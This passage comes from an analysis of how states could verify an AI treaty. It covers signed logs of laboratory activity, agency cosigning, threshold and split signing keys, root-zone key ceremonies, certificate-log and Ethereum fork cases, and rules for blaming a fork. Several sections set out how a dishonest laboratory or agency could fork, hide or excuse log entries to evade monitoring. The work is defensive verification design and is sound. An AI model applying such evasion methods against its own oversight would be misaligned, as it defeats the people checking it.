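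Legal limits matter most here. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that any signatory of the test-ban treaty can have all the monitoring data, but that the CTBTO still makes separate agreements with national tsunami warning centres before sending them readings. If a laboratory's records are confidential, the agency might be allowed to tell a small state only that it had found no problem, and the state could not check this. The agreement should at least entitle every party to the checkpoints, whatever confidentiality rules apply to the records.

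### Storing, cosigning, ruling or signing

An agency that keeps checkpoints could also take on other powers. Each makes it more useful when it is honest and more dangerous when it is not:

| The agency... | Benefit if it is honest | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| only stores checkpoints | The parties have a lasting common archive | Hide checkpoints or deny having received them |
| also cosigns them | Readers who require its cosignature cannot end up with different histories | Cosign two histories for the laboratory, or hold up the log by refusing to sign |
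| also rules on gaps | The parties get one answer on whether a missing checkpoint had a good excuse | Excuse a friendly laboratory or condemn a rival's |
| signs the log itself | The laboratory cannot fork the log alone | Omit or add entries, and fork the log alone |

Cosigning is worth the risk because it can prevent a fork, while an archive can only help to expose one later. The cosignature also serves as a receipt, so the agency cannot later deny having seen the checkpoint. The parties could keep a captured agency from stopping the log by letting readers accept cosignatures from a quorum of states instead.

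The agency can report whether a valid checkpoint arrived for a given time in a signed statement that others can compare with their own records. Deciding whether the laboratory had a good reason for a gap requires judgement, and each bloc would have a strong motive to capture the agency if it held that power. The CTBTO leaves such judgements to its members, which may be one reason so many governments have accepted a single data centre. However, the treaty has not entered into force, so the arrangement has not yet had to handle a formal accusation.

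Having the agency sign the log would be the largest change. The laboratory would send its entries to the agency, which would build the tree and issue the checkpoints. If an entry were missing, State B could not tell whether the laboratory had failed to send it or the agency had left it out. To settle this, the laboratory would still have to sign every batch of entries, and the agency would have to sign a receipt for each.

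The agency would also have to handle far more data. In the most wasteful case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, the hashes come to 200 petabytes a year, or about 550 terabytes a day. That is some 18,000 times the traffic on the CTBTO's network. Even with far fewer hashes, the agency would be doing work that the laboratory can do itself under supervision. It is better for the laboratory to sign, and for the agency to store, cosign and report gaps.

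### The copies that would expose a dishonest agency

An agency acting alone cannot forge a checkpoint, because it does not have the laboratory's private key. It can still claim that the laboratory never sent one, perhaps to help State B make an accusation. The laboratory can disprove this by producing its copy of the checkpoint with the agency's cosignature. But if the agency received the checkpoint and refused to cosign it, the laboratory would need another recipient to confirm that it had sent the checkpoint on time.

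Suppose instead that the agency helps the laboratory. In June they decide to change an entry from March, so they build a new history, sign it and replace every checkpoint in the agency's archive. Anyone outside the agency, such as State B, can still expose them with a single saved checkpoint that covers the original entry.

If the laboratory and the agency have shown State B a separate history from the start, exposing the fork requires an honestly kept copy of each history, such as State B's and a neutral state's. The two states must compare their copies directly, because a dishonest agency acting as intermediary could falsely report that they match.

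If up to *f* holders may lie or fail to keep their copies, the parties need *f* + 2 holders outside the agency to be sure of two honest ones. With State A's bloc of three among the holders, *f* is 3 and the parties need five holders, half the ten witnesses that the quorum rule required. Fewer are enough because holders only have to produce evidence of a fork, not prevent one or keep the log running.

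The smallest workable arrangement therefore has three sets of copies outside the agency. The laboratory keeps its cosigned checkpoints to protect itself against false accusations. State B and a neutral state that both sides trust each keep a full set. These two states should receive every checkpoint directly from the laboratory and compare their copies every hour. Any other state that relies on the log can check its latest checkpoint against either of theirs.

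## Signing keys split among several parties

Copies of the log held outside the agency can expose a fork only after the laboratory has signed two conflicting histories. If the parties split the log's signing key among themselves, the laboratory could not sign a checkpoint alone. However, the other parties could stop the log by refusing to sign, and a signature made with an ordinary split key does not show which parties took part.

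### Dividing a secret with a straight line

The usual way to divide a key is Shamir secret sharing. Suppose the private key is the number 7, and any two of the laboratory, State B and the agency should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3. Its height at any point *x* is 7 + 3*x*. The laboratory gets the height at 1 (10), State B gets the height at 2 (13), and the agency gets the height at 3 (16).

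It takes two points to fix a line, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. The laboratory and State B can find the crossing by calculating 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, and State B and the agency can find it by calculating 3 × 13 − 2 × 16 = 7. The multipliers depend only on which holders take part. To require three shares, the parties would use a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds need curves of higher degree.

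With small whole numbers, a share gives some hint of the secret. Real systems avoid this with arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime number, so one share leaves every possible key equally likely.

The scheme's weak point is that whoever draws the line knows the key. If the laboratory draws it, the laboratory could keep the key, 7, and go on signing alone.

### Making a key that nobody ever holds

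In distributed key generation, each party draws a line of its own and privately sends each of the others one point on it:

| | Laboratory's point | State B's point | Agency's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's line, 2 + *x* | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| State B's line, 4 + *x* | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Agency's line, 1 + *x* | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum, which becomes the share | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Each party adds up its own column. The sums are the same shares as before and lie on the line 7 + 3*x*, although no single party chose that line. The private key is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, and each party knows only the number it contributed.

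A party could cheat by sending out points that do not lie on one line. Each party therefore also publishes scrambled versions of the two numbers that define its line. Nobody can unscramble them, but the other parties can use them to check the points they received. The scrambled versions of 2, 4 and 1 also combine to give the public key.

### Signing in two rounds

The holders must also be able to sign with their shares without anyone putting the key together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one method, known as FROST or RFC 9591. It comes from the research body that works alongside the IETF and is not a formal internet standard. A coordinator, which could be the laboratory, chooses which holders take part and passes messages between them.

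1. Each holder picks two random numbers for this signature only. It keeps them secret and sends the coordinator scrambled versions, called commitments.
2. The coordinator sends every holder the checkpoint and the full list of commitments. Each holder uses them to calculate a number called the challenge. It multiplies the challenge by its share and by its multiplier, adds a mask made from its random numbers, and returns the result.

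The coordinator then adds up the results. Suppose the laboratory and State B sign, and the challenge is 5. Their multipliers are 2 and −1, as in the first calculation above. Without masks, the laboratory would send 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 and State B would send −1 × 13 × 5 = −65. These add up to 35, which is the challenge times the key, 5 × 7, although neither party has calculated the key. But anyone who saw the 100 could work out the laboratory's share. With masks of 4 and 9, they send 104 and −56 instead, which add up to 48. A single signer with the key 7 and a mask of 13 would have produced the same number.

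The mask also depends on the checkpoint and on everyone's commitments, which stops an attacker from combining pieces of different sessions into a forgery. Holders must delete their random numbers after use, because a holder that used the same numbers for several signatures would reveal its share. Restoring a signing device from an old backup is dangerous because it can bring deleted numbers back.

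One version of FROST produces signatures that ordinary Ed25519 software accepts, so State B could check them without a special program. Each holder sends about 100 bytes per signature. One malformed result spoils the signature, but the coordinator can test each result separately and identify the holder that sent the bad one. FROST has no such test for a holder that does not respond. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding offenders from later sessions, which in a treaty would mean expelling a state.

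They specify key generation only for the case where one trusted dealer hands out the shares. Rival states would have to agree on a separate protocol for distributed key generation and have their own experts examine it.

### Who gets the blame for a fork

People use "split key" for several arrangements that protect against different things. The simplest is to make a whole key, hand out shares, and put the key back together whenever it is needed. Whoever controls the machine that does this can copy the key. With a threshold key, such as one used with FROST, the parties sign using their shares without putting the key back together. With separate cosignatures, each party signs with its own key, and there is no joint key.

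| | Key split after creation | Threshold key | Separate cosignatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one machine ever hold the whole key? | Yes | No, if the parties generated it jointly | There is no joint key |
| What does a reader receive? | One signature | One signature | One signature per party |
| Can a reader tell who signed? | No | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for a treaty. Suppose ten parties hold shares of the log key, seven must act together to sign, and two checkpoints for ten o'clock have valid signatures but different roots. At least four holders must have helped to sign both. But the signature looks the same whichever seven made it, so nobody can tell from it which holders signed both. State A's bloc can accuse State B's, and an honest neutral state cannot clear its name. If each checkpoint carried seven separate cosignatures instead, the culprits would be the parties whose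 names appeared on both.

Records of the signing sessions would not prove who took part. In the example with three shares, the laboratory and the agency could pool their shares of 10 and 16, reconstruct the line and calculate State B's share of 13. They could then fabricate the record of a session in which State B appears to have taken part. To prevent that, each holder would have to sign its messages with its own key, and the parties would then have separate signatures anyway.

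Accountable threshold signatures give each holder an independent key and produce a signature that identifies the signers. The CoSi system of Syta and colleagues comes close to this, since its compact signature records which witnesses were absent. The drawback is that readers need every holder's public key and the list of signers to check a signature.

Boneh and Komlo (2022), in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, proposed a compromise in which the public cannot tell who signed, but someone with a secret tracing key can. Their general construction is inefficient, so they also designed two faster versions based on Schnorr signatures, the type that FROST produces. The approach suits a company that wants to keep its internal workings private. States that cosign a log have little reason to hide the fact, and they would have to agree on who holds the tracing key. If the agency held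 it and were captured, it could refuse to name the culprits.

Smaller signatures are also of little benefit here. Seven Ed25519 signatures take 448 bytes and one FROST signature takes 64, so a threshold key would save only about 3.4 megabytes over a year of hourly checkpoints.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root-zone key

In one well-documented example, several people share control of the root-zone key of the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Computers use signatures to check that the system's answers are genuine, and the root-zone key is at the top of the chain of signatures. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its affiliate PTI, which publishes its rules under the name IANA.

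*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) explains that two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, keep the DNS root zone's key-signing key in hardware security modules. These tamper-resistant devices can sign with a key without releasing it. Each site has its own seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a module. The officers must belong to separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists officers from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka.

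Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them can restore it. Each year they have to prove that they still have their shares.

About four times a year, officers and staff meet for a key ceremony, where they use the root-zone key to sign the keys for daily use over the next three months. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, most ceremonies take three to four hours, and organisers invite more than three officers in case of travel problems. A script lists every step, and staff may depart from it if witnesses see the change and someone records it. Staff stream the ceremony, and anyone can check the material afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the devices' logs and a certificate for the destruction of two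 old modules.

The officers control access to a machine that contains the whole key, so this is not a threshold signature. The smartcards that activate the machine stay in deposit boxes at the site, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. IANA publishes the PIN for the smartcards, 11223344, so the PIN adds no protection and security depends on who can reach the cards.

### Two ceremonies that did not go to plan

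On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo were upgrading the lock on a safe. The lock indicated that they had dialled the right combination, but the bolt did not move. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a delay and named the Virginia site as a fallback. Davies recounts that drilling the safe took about 20 hours over two days and set off the lock's defences against burglars. The organisers worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was opened, leaving the ceremony without a quorum. The ceremony took place four days late.

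The pandemic disrupted the next key signing ceremony, planned for Culpeper in April. Spreading the officers around the world makes collusion harder, but Davies writes that in such a crisis it is "basically your worst enemy". ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, ranging from proceeding as normal to leaving the root zone unsigned, which carried a high risk of widespread outages. Another was to hold the ceremony with only local staff present. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

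ICANN went ahead with the ceremony using local staff. Four officers sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles and followed by video. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, seven people were in the room, and they signed nine months of keys instead of three so that nobody would have to meet again that year. The officers had agreed to the ceremony, and it succeeded. A laboratory could not sign ahead in the same way, because it cannot sign a checkpoint for log entries that do not exist yet.

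### What rival states could not accept

State B could accept the scripts, cameras and published logs, but it could hardly accept the shared module. If State A's industry built the module, State B would have to trust that it did not leak the key or make extra signatures. Certification would not help much, since IANA's policy relies on an American federal standard. The states may also have few suppliers to choose from. *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (Davies, 2023) reported that IANA had picked its modules partly because no other viable device had the highest certification. It also reported that the maker had stopped producing them and that they could not export the private key to another company's device.

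State B would also object to the location, since both root-zone sites are in the United States and the *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016) from ICANN describes both ICANN and PTI as California nonprofits. In 2020, ICANN's board listed a government closing the site among the risks. ICANN also designed the sites so that staff could hold ceremonies without the officers in an emergency. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff are to film themselves drilling the deposit boxes if they cannot get the officers or their keys in time.

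Davies says the design aims mainly to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it detects a break-in. That is sensible when everyone trusts the operator to replace the key. But if State A were the host, it could openly drill the boxes during a crisis and start signing.

Distributed key generation and FROST avoid the shared module. Each party can generate its share on a device it trusts and keep the device at home. If State A's device is rigged, it exposes only State A's share. But if enough holders buy the same model, a back door in it could give the manufacturer enough shares to sign.

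Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes Sandia's electronic seals for containers of nuclear material. The later models generate their own private keys and protect them against tampering as Sandia's other sensors do. But each seal signs alone, and only the inspectorate has to trust it. Having rival governments sign jointly, each on its own device, would go beyond this precedent, so the parties should test it before they depend on it.

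Coram and colleagues also describe an attack that would work against distributed key generation, in which an operator that controls the network intercepts a device's public key and substitutes its own. If messages between State B and the agency passed through the laboratory, the laboratory could pose as each to the other and collect the points they meant to exchange. In Sandia's third design, the inspectorate prevents substitution by signing each device's public key over a secure channel before the device goes into use.

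In 1997, Craft proposed a public-key system for the test-ban network to address the same need. He was mainly concerned with how members could trust keys that others generate and distribute, and his abstract does not mention splitting keys. Rivals would have to exchange authentic keys before generating a joint one, and his proposal is better evidence for how they could do that than for the joint key itself.

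### The case for splitting the laboratory's log key

Suppose the laboratory, the agency and eight states each hold one share of the log key, and seven shares are needed to sign. The laboratory can no longer fork the log alone, and a thief who breaks into its computers gets only one of the seven shares needed. A bug like the one that made sigstore-go miscount its logs could not let too few signers pass, because fewer than seven shares cannot produce a valid signature.

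Splitting a signing key does not ensure that anyone checks the log. Connolly and colleagues let each application decide which messages a holder may sign. Unless every holder checks the consistency proof and remembers the last checkpoint, as a witness does, honest holders could sign two conflicting histories of the log. The threshold must also be calculated in the same way as a quorum of witnesses.

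Refusals do more damage with a split key than with cosigning. If four of the ten key holders refuse to sign, the other six cannot produce a signature, and nobody gets a checkpoint. With cosigning, readers still get a checkpoint with the laboratory's signature and six cosignatures when four of ten witnesses refuse. State B can accept that checkpoint under its own rule if its witness is among the six. It has no such choice with a threshold key, because the same threshold applies to every reader.

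The parties could require the laboratory's own signature alongside the joint one, so that the other holders could not forge a checkpoint. A fork would then at least be evidence that the laboratory, or someone who had stolen its key, had signed both versions. But the joint signature would then serve the same purpose as a set of cosignatures, without showing which holders had signed.

The parties could instead use the joint key only at ceremonies, as ICANN does, to approve a working key for the laboratory every three months. A boycott would then take effect only when the latest approval expired. But the laboratory would sign the hourly checkpoints alone and could fork the log between ceremonies, so the parties would still need witnesses.

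Separate signatures from the laboratory and its witnesses are better for the log itself than a threshold key, which makes more sense inside a single institution. The agency could split its cosigning key among five officials from different blocs and require any three to sign, each on a separate machine. A spy in one office could not cosign a false history alone, and two absences would not stop the agency's work. If the agency did cosign a fork, outsiders could not tell which officials were responsible, but they would know that the agency was accountable.

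## Two conflicting signed checkpoints as evidence of a violation

However the parties divide the keys, a forked log leaves two conflicting checkpoints with valid signatures from the same log key. State B can show them to the agency, other states or the press. They prove that the key was used to sign two histories, but not that State A broke the agreement, because a stolen key, a software fault or restoring an old backup can also fork a log.

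### Same size, different roots

In the ten o'clock example, the agency and State B hold checkpoints that both cover eight entries but have different roots. The evidence is these two checkpoints and the public key that the laboratory registered when the agreement began. With post-quantum signatures, the checkpoints take up about five kilobytes. Anyone can verify both signatures, confirm that the log and the size are the same, and compare the roots, without connecting to the laboratory or seeing any log entries. State B does not have to reveal how it got its checkpoint, which helps if the source was a defector.

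### Different sizes

If the checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, their roots should differ anyway, so the accuser has to show that no consistency proof connects them. Ayer (2017) reported such a case in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (an STH, or signed tree head, is a checkpoint). Venafi's certificate log had signed one checkpoint for 90,161 entries and another for 90,167. When Ayer requested a consistency proof, the log returned nine hashes that did not connect the two.

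A valid consistency proof might still exist, but a party that holds the hashes of the longer history can check this without the laboratory. Suppose State B's checkpoint covers four entries and the agency's covers eight. The agency produces one hash covering entries 1-4 and another covering entries 5-8, which combine to give the root that the laboratory signed for eight entries. The first hash must therefore be the root for the first four entries in that history. If State B's checkpoint has a different root, no valid consistency proof can exist. This evidence is as short as a consistency proof, and anyone can check it offline.

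Ayer used a similar method in 2020. In *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, he reported that a log had signed a checkpoint for 228,935 entries on 4 November, two weeks after growing past that size. Less than a second later, it signed another for 454,600 entries. His monitor had downloaded the entries, so he could calculate the real root at 228,935 entries and show that it differed from the one the log had signed.

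Only a party that stores the full set of hashes in an AI log could check for itself whether two checkpoints of different sizes are consistent. If State B doesn't store them, it has to challenge the laboratory to prove consistency. The agreement could avoid most such challenges by numbering the hours and forbidding the laboratory to sign two different checkpoints for the same hour. Two signed checkpoints for ten o'clock that differed in size or root would then be enough to prove a violation.

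### The wrong bit in Yeti 2022

A single checkpoint can also conflict with the log's own entries. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, recounts that his monitor raised an alarm on 30 June 2021 about Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert. The log had signed a root that did not match the 65,569,149 entries it covered. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash in the tree began with the hexadecimal byte b6 instead of b7, a difference of one bit. In a message to a mailing list, he said the most likely explanation was a hardware error caused by a cosmic ray or something similar.

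DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have had to either find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can do in practice, or sign a second root for the same number of entries, which would have forked the log. DigiCert lost another log, Nessie 2024, to a bit flip in May 2023.

An AI agreement could be more lenient about a single wrong bit in a logged hash. If the laboratory produces a record whose hash matches the logged one in 255 of 256 bits, the record is almost certainly genuine. Accepting one wrong bit would make a substitute record only 257 times easier to find, and finding one would still be infeasible. Inspectors could therefore accept the record and let the log continue, although their software would need a rule for such exceptions.

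### From two signatures to a breach

To conclude from a fork that State A broke the agreement, State B has to establish four things:

1. The laboratory's key signed both checkpoints.
2. The laboratory, and through it State A, controlled the key.
3. The laboratory signed both on purpose.
4. The fork hid something that the agreement prohibits.

The table tests these premises against four innocent explanations:

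| What happened | Key signed both? | Laboratory controlled the key? | On purpose? | Hid banned work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the key | Yes | Not exclusively | No | No |
| An intruder framed the laboratory by using its signing machine | Yes | Only on paper | No | No |
| Faulty software signed two histories | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Staff restored an old backup | Yes | Yes | No | No |

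The first premise is close to certain once everyone agrees on the public key. Each checkpoint should also name its log, since an operator might use one key for two logs, as Izenpe did.

It is harder to prove that the laboratory itself signed both checkpoints, because anyone who stole its key, including State B, could produce a second history with valid signatures. A forged checkpoint would lack cosignatures from other states, but so might a genuine one that the laboratory had shown only to State B. The agreement could count a fork as proven only when both checkpoints have a quorum of cosignatures. A forger would then need help from several witnesses, but the laboratory could go unpunished for an attempted fork that fell short of the quorum. A better rule would have State B pass each checkpoint to the agency on arrival, so that it could not use a stolen key months later to forge an old one.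 Splitting the key would make theft harder but could obscure who had signed.

Even if the laboratory controlled its key, State A's government may not have known about the fork. The agreement can address this by making each state answerable for the log keys that data centres on its territory register.

Venafi's account in Ayer's thread shows how a fork can happen by accident. The last good backup dated from 17:36, and the log kept growing after that. At 18:55 an automatic system shut down the machine. Its replacement loaded the old backup and at 22:22 signed a checkpoint that conflicted with earlier ones. This checkpoint was online for about two minutes and reached nine monitors. Google's two monitors missed it because they checked the log just before and just after that window.

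A dishonest laboratory could restore a backup on purpose and claim it was an accident, but that would not explain every fork. Restoring an old backup removes recent entries but does not replace the record of a large training run with entries for routine customer requests. An accidental fork is also unlikely to last for weeks or to reach only selected readers. Invented entries, a long duration and selective delivery therefore suggest that the laboratory acted deliberately, although an intruder with lasting access could produce all three.

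The agreement can also make accidental conflicts rarer. Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs, keeps the latest signed checkpoint of each log in a separate store. The store accepts a new checkpoint only if the current one is still the one the program expects. This prevents two copies of the program from forking the log by mistake. If every laboratory had to use this safeguard, it would be much less plausible for one to blame conflicting checkpoints on restoring the wrong backup.

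For the fourth premise, inspectors have to find where the histories differ. They can start at the two roots and follow the differing hashes down. In the example, hash 1-4 is the same in both trees, so they go to 5-8, then to 5-6, and reach entry 6 in three steps. A tree over a year of network traffic would take 53 steps. The laboratory then has to open both versions of the record. At Venafi, the six entries missing from the faulty tree were ordinary certificates, which the company published. If the laboratory says it has lost its records, State B has proof of a fork but not of banned work.

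### What Ethereum's penalties punish

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ether, punishes conflicting signatures automatically. Its validators deposit ether and sign votes on which blocks of transactions to accept. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same time slot, or two conflicting votes, another validator can publish the evidence in a block. The network then destroys part of the offender's deposit and removes the offender from the validator set, a penalty known as slashing.

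According to ethereum.org's *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator with 32 ETH immediately loses 0.0078125 ETH, one part in 4,096. Removal takes 36 days, and halfway through comes a second penalty that depends on how much stake the network has slashed around the same time. eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide by Benjamin Edgington, gives the formula. A validator with stake *B* loses

min(*B*, 3*SB*/*T*)

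where *S* is the stake of all recently slashed validators and *T* is the total stake. If 1% of all stake belongs to slashed validators, each loses about 3% of its own. If a third does, they lose everything.

The formula is lenient with isolated cases because one validator poses little threat to the network. That reasoning does not apply well to AI, because one laboratory could use a single fork to hide a dangerous project.

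Ethereum's record suggests that double signing is usually accidental, although the ethereum.org page describes it as very difficult to do by accident and a sign of malicious intent. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. As far as Edgington could determine, every slashing came from an operator running the same key on two machines, perhaps to avoid downtime, except for one validator that attacked a service for trading blocks.

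Two later cases fit the pattern. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that the network slashed 39 validators on 10 September 2025 after their owner, Ankr, mistakenly started a second copy of them during maintenance. About an hour and a half earlier, the network had slashed another validator for signing two votes. SSV Labs found only one of the two signatures in its records and could not say where the other came from.

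Ethereum aims for a guarantee called accountable safety. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) defines this to mean that, after a safety violation, cryptographic proof identifies at least a set number of violators and almost never an honest validator. "Honest" here means following the protocol. An operator who carelessly runs one key on two machines has broken the protocol, so the proof correctly identifies a violator but doesn't show intent to cheat.

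### Whom the evidence can correctly blame

In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) examined which parties a transparency system can identify as responsible. They modelled certificate logs in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist. In their model, an attacker can read, block and invent messages but cannot break hashes or signatures. A system passes only if it identifies every party whose misconduct caused the harm and nobody else.

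They considered two harms. A certificate authority may issue a false certificate that a browser accepts, or a log may hide a certificate that it promised to publish. In each system, a monitor looks for false certificates:

| System | Can it blame the authority for a false certificate? | Can it blame the log for hiding one? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate logs | Only if the logs and the monitor are honest | No |
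| Browsers send the monitor certificates and the logs' promises | If the monitor is honest | If the monitor is honest |
| The monitor also signs receipts | Yes, and it can blame a dishonest monitor too | If the monitor is honest |
| Browsers send the monitor checkpoints | Only if the logs and the monitor are honest | If the monitor is honest |

Tamarin found several attacks. In the ordinary system, a log operator can hide a false certificate from an honest monitor, so the monitor blames nobody. A dishonest monitor can receive a false certificate and do nothing, and without receipts nobody can prove that it had the certificate. When browsers share only checkpoints, a log operator can prove to a browser that the log holds a certificate and then give the monitor a proof that fails. The monitor correctly blames the operator but cannot tell whether the certificate was false or harmless.

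Like that monitor, State B can use the two checkpoints to attribute the fork to the laboratory's key, but it needs the records to determine what the laboratory was doing.

Treitz and Künnemann also describe how an attacker on the network can frame an honest log. The attacker replays one of the log's old messages, the monitor's check fails, and the monitor blames the log. Their model rules out this attack by assuming a private channel, and real certificate logs use authenticated connections. To prevent replays, State B should include a new random number each time it challenges the laboratory for a proof, and the laboratory should sign that number together with its answer.

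Their model treats a log whose key has leaked as corrupt, so blaming the victim of a key theft can count as "correct". The results therefore do not establish whether a key was stolen. The model also leaves punishment outside the protocol.

### Who should answer for a fork

The simplest rule is strict liability, under which State A is responsible for everything the laboratory's key signs, whatever the cause. Google's Chrome applies such a rule to certificate logs. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) announced that Chrome would retire a log because its key might have been stolen. He explained that Chrome treated nearly all log incidents alike because it could not distinguish accidents from intentional misbehaviour.

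Strict liability works on the web because the penalty does little damage. Browsers require each certificate to carry promises from several logs, so websites keep working if one log is lost. Ayer counted seven logs that had failed before Yeti without affecting web users. States would be less willing to accept strict liability if an error caused by a cosmic ray could lead to sanctions against them. Strict liability would suit modest consequences, such as replacing the log and paying for an extra inspection.

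A second rule would require the laboratory to explain a fork within a set time. Ankr identified its mistake about two and a half hours after SSV Labs noticed the slashings. Venafi published a timeline about 30 hours after Ayer's report, and TrustAsia took about 62 hours. Three days therefore seems a fair deadline for a first explanation, and missing it would itself be a violation. The laboratory would also have to preserve the signing machine and open both versions of the first entry that differs.

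Inspectors would still have to test the explanation, because operators have an interest in how they describe their failures. Venafi first wrote that it had missed a consistency check before restoring the data. Days later, it blamed the cloud outage, "not an operator error".

In a graded inspection, the parties would match their response to what they find. They might begin with the two checkpoints and the laboratory's explanation, then examine the differing records in a secure facility, and finally send inspectors to the signing machine and the chips. Cankaya, who has proposed this kind of escalation for AI verification, warns that the threat of detection deters a cheat less if he knows that others may accept a malfunction as an excuse. He also warns that false alarms will quickly destroy the agreement if the monitoring side treats every bug as a deliberate violation. He recommends testing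 the system beforehand to learn which faults are typical, and agreeing on steps that end in a finding of either error or malice.

An example with invented numbers shows why both dangers matter. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres, each with a 1% chance of an accidental fork in a year, and one laboratory a year forks its log on purpose. The parties would see about eleven forks a year, ten of them accidental. If compulsory locks prevented nine in ten accidents, about half the remaining forks would be deliberate, and each fork would warrant much closer scrutiny. Even without locks, the chance of two accidental forks at the same data centre in one year would be about 1 in 20,000, if the accidents were independent. A second fork should therefore lead straight to an inspection, even if the laboratory has a plausible excuse.

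The three rules work best together. Strict liability would cover the cost of repair, the deadline would stop the laboratory from stalling, and the inspections would establish whether State A had broken the ban. The parties should also allow for a finding of "unexplained", because an investigation may not find the cause, as with the lone validator slashed in September 2025. Each unexplained fork could count against the laboratory if another occurs.

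### When both sides accept the proof

Nobody in the Venafi discussion doubted that the log had signed both checkpoints, but the experts disagreed about the penalty. Ben Laurie, who had helped write the Certificate Transparency standard, opposed removing the log if Venafi could show that it now contained all the certificates from the faulty tree. He thought it would then have met the intent of the system, if not its exact requirements. Ayer replied that monitors could no longer check the log automatically, because the conflicting checkpoint would keep setting off alarms. Sleevi also favoured removal. Google could decide for Chrome without anyone else's consent.

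No one has that power over State A. It could accept that both signatures were valid but blame an intruder. To prove this, it might have to let a rival inspect its computer security, which even an innocent government might refuse to do. State B could also have political reasons to ignore a real violation in order to save the agreement, or to exaggerate an accident in order to leave the agreement.

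Automatic penalties do not fully avoid the problem. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) points out that if Ethereum splits into two finalized histories, a validator may lose its deposit in one and keep it in the other. Rival blocs could likewise keep separate records of whether State A had broken the agreement, unless they had decided in advance whose finding would count.

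## Late, missing and blocked checkpoints

A laboratory that sends no checkpoint leaves no signed evidence, unlike one that forks its log and so signs two checkpoints that contradict each other. If the ten o'clock checkpoint never reaches State B, the cause could be a broken cable, a power cut or a cover-up, and State B has no document that would help a tribunal determine which.

An expected entry or checkpoint can fail to appear in three ways. The laboratory may promise to log an entry but never add it to the tree. It may fail to issue a checkpoint within the hour. Or it may issue a checkpoint that never reaches State B because someone has lost or blocked it on the way.

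Of these failures, only leaving an entry out of the log can leave signed evidence. Suppose the laboratory signs a promise at 9.15 to log an entry by 10.15, but the 11.00 checkpoint does not cover it. Anyone with a full set of the log's hashes can rebuild the tree, check that its root matches the one the laboratory signed, and show that the entry is missing. The promise and the checkpoint then contradict each other, much as two forked checkpoints do. When a whole checkpoint is missing, State B knows only that nothing arrived, and cannot tell from this whether the laboratory failed to sign or somebody stopped the message.

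### A checkpoint every hour, even when nothing has happened

The agreement should fix the times at which the laboratory signs checkpoints. If the laboratory signed one only when it had new entries, State B could not tell whether there was nothing to log or the connection had been cut. If nothing has been logged since ten o'clock, the eleven o'clock checkpoint has the same root and number of entries as the last one, and only the time changes. If it does not arrive, State B, the agency and the other readers know within minutes that something is wrong, and each can sign a note of what it did and did not receive. Notes from ten readers are much harder to dismiss than a note from one, though they are not proof, since all ten could agree to lie.

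The time in each checkpoint matters too, because without it whoever controls the line could resend the ten o'clock checkpoint all night and State B would think the log was idle. According to *Timestamp reflections* (Sigsum, 2022), Sigsum originally put timestamps in its checkpoints so that monitors could be sure that what they received was fresh.

### How Google's Aviator log missed its deadline

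In the original design for certificate logs, the operator signs a promise to include a certificate within a set time, called the maximum merge delay. By convention this is 24 hours (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). It is a publication deadline, the longest time allowed between an event and its appearance under a published checkpoint. It limits how long an attacker can use a false certificate before the victim has a chance to find it.

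On 16 October 2016, Google's Aviator log missed the deadline. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) reports that some heavy users had created a large backlog of certificates within six hours, and that a safeguard against flooding had not switched on in time. Over three days, the delay rose from its usual hour and a half to 26.2 hours. Engineers closed the log to new submissions for several hours without announcing it, but five signing runs in a row still contained late certificates, about 182,500 in total based on the ranges in the report. Aviator kept signing checkpoints every hour or two throughout, so monitoring only for missing checkpoints would not have detected the problem.

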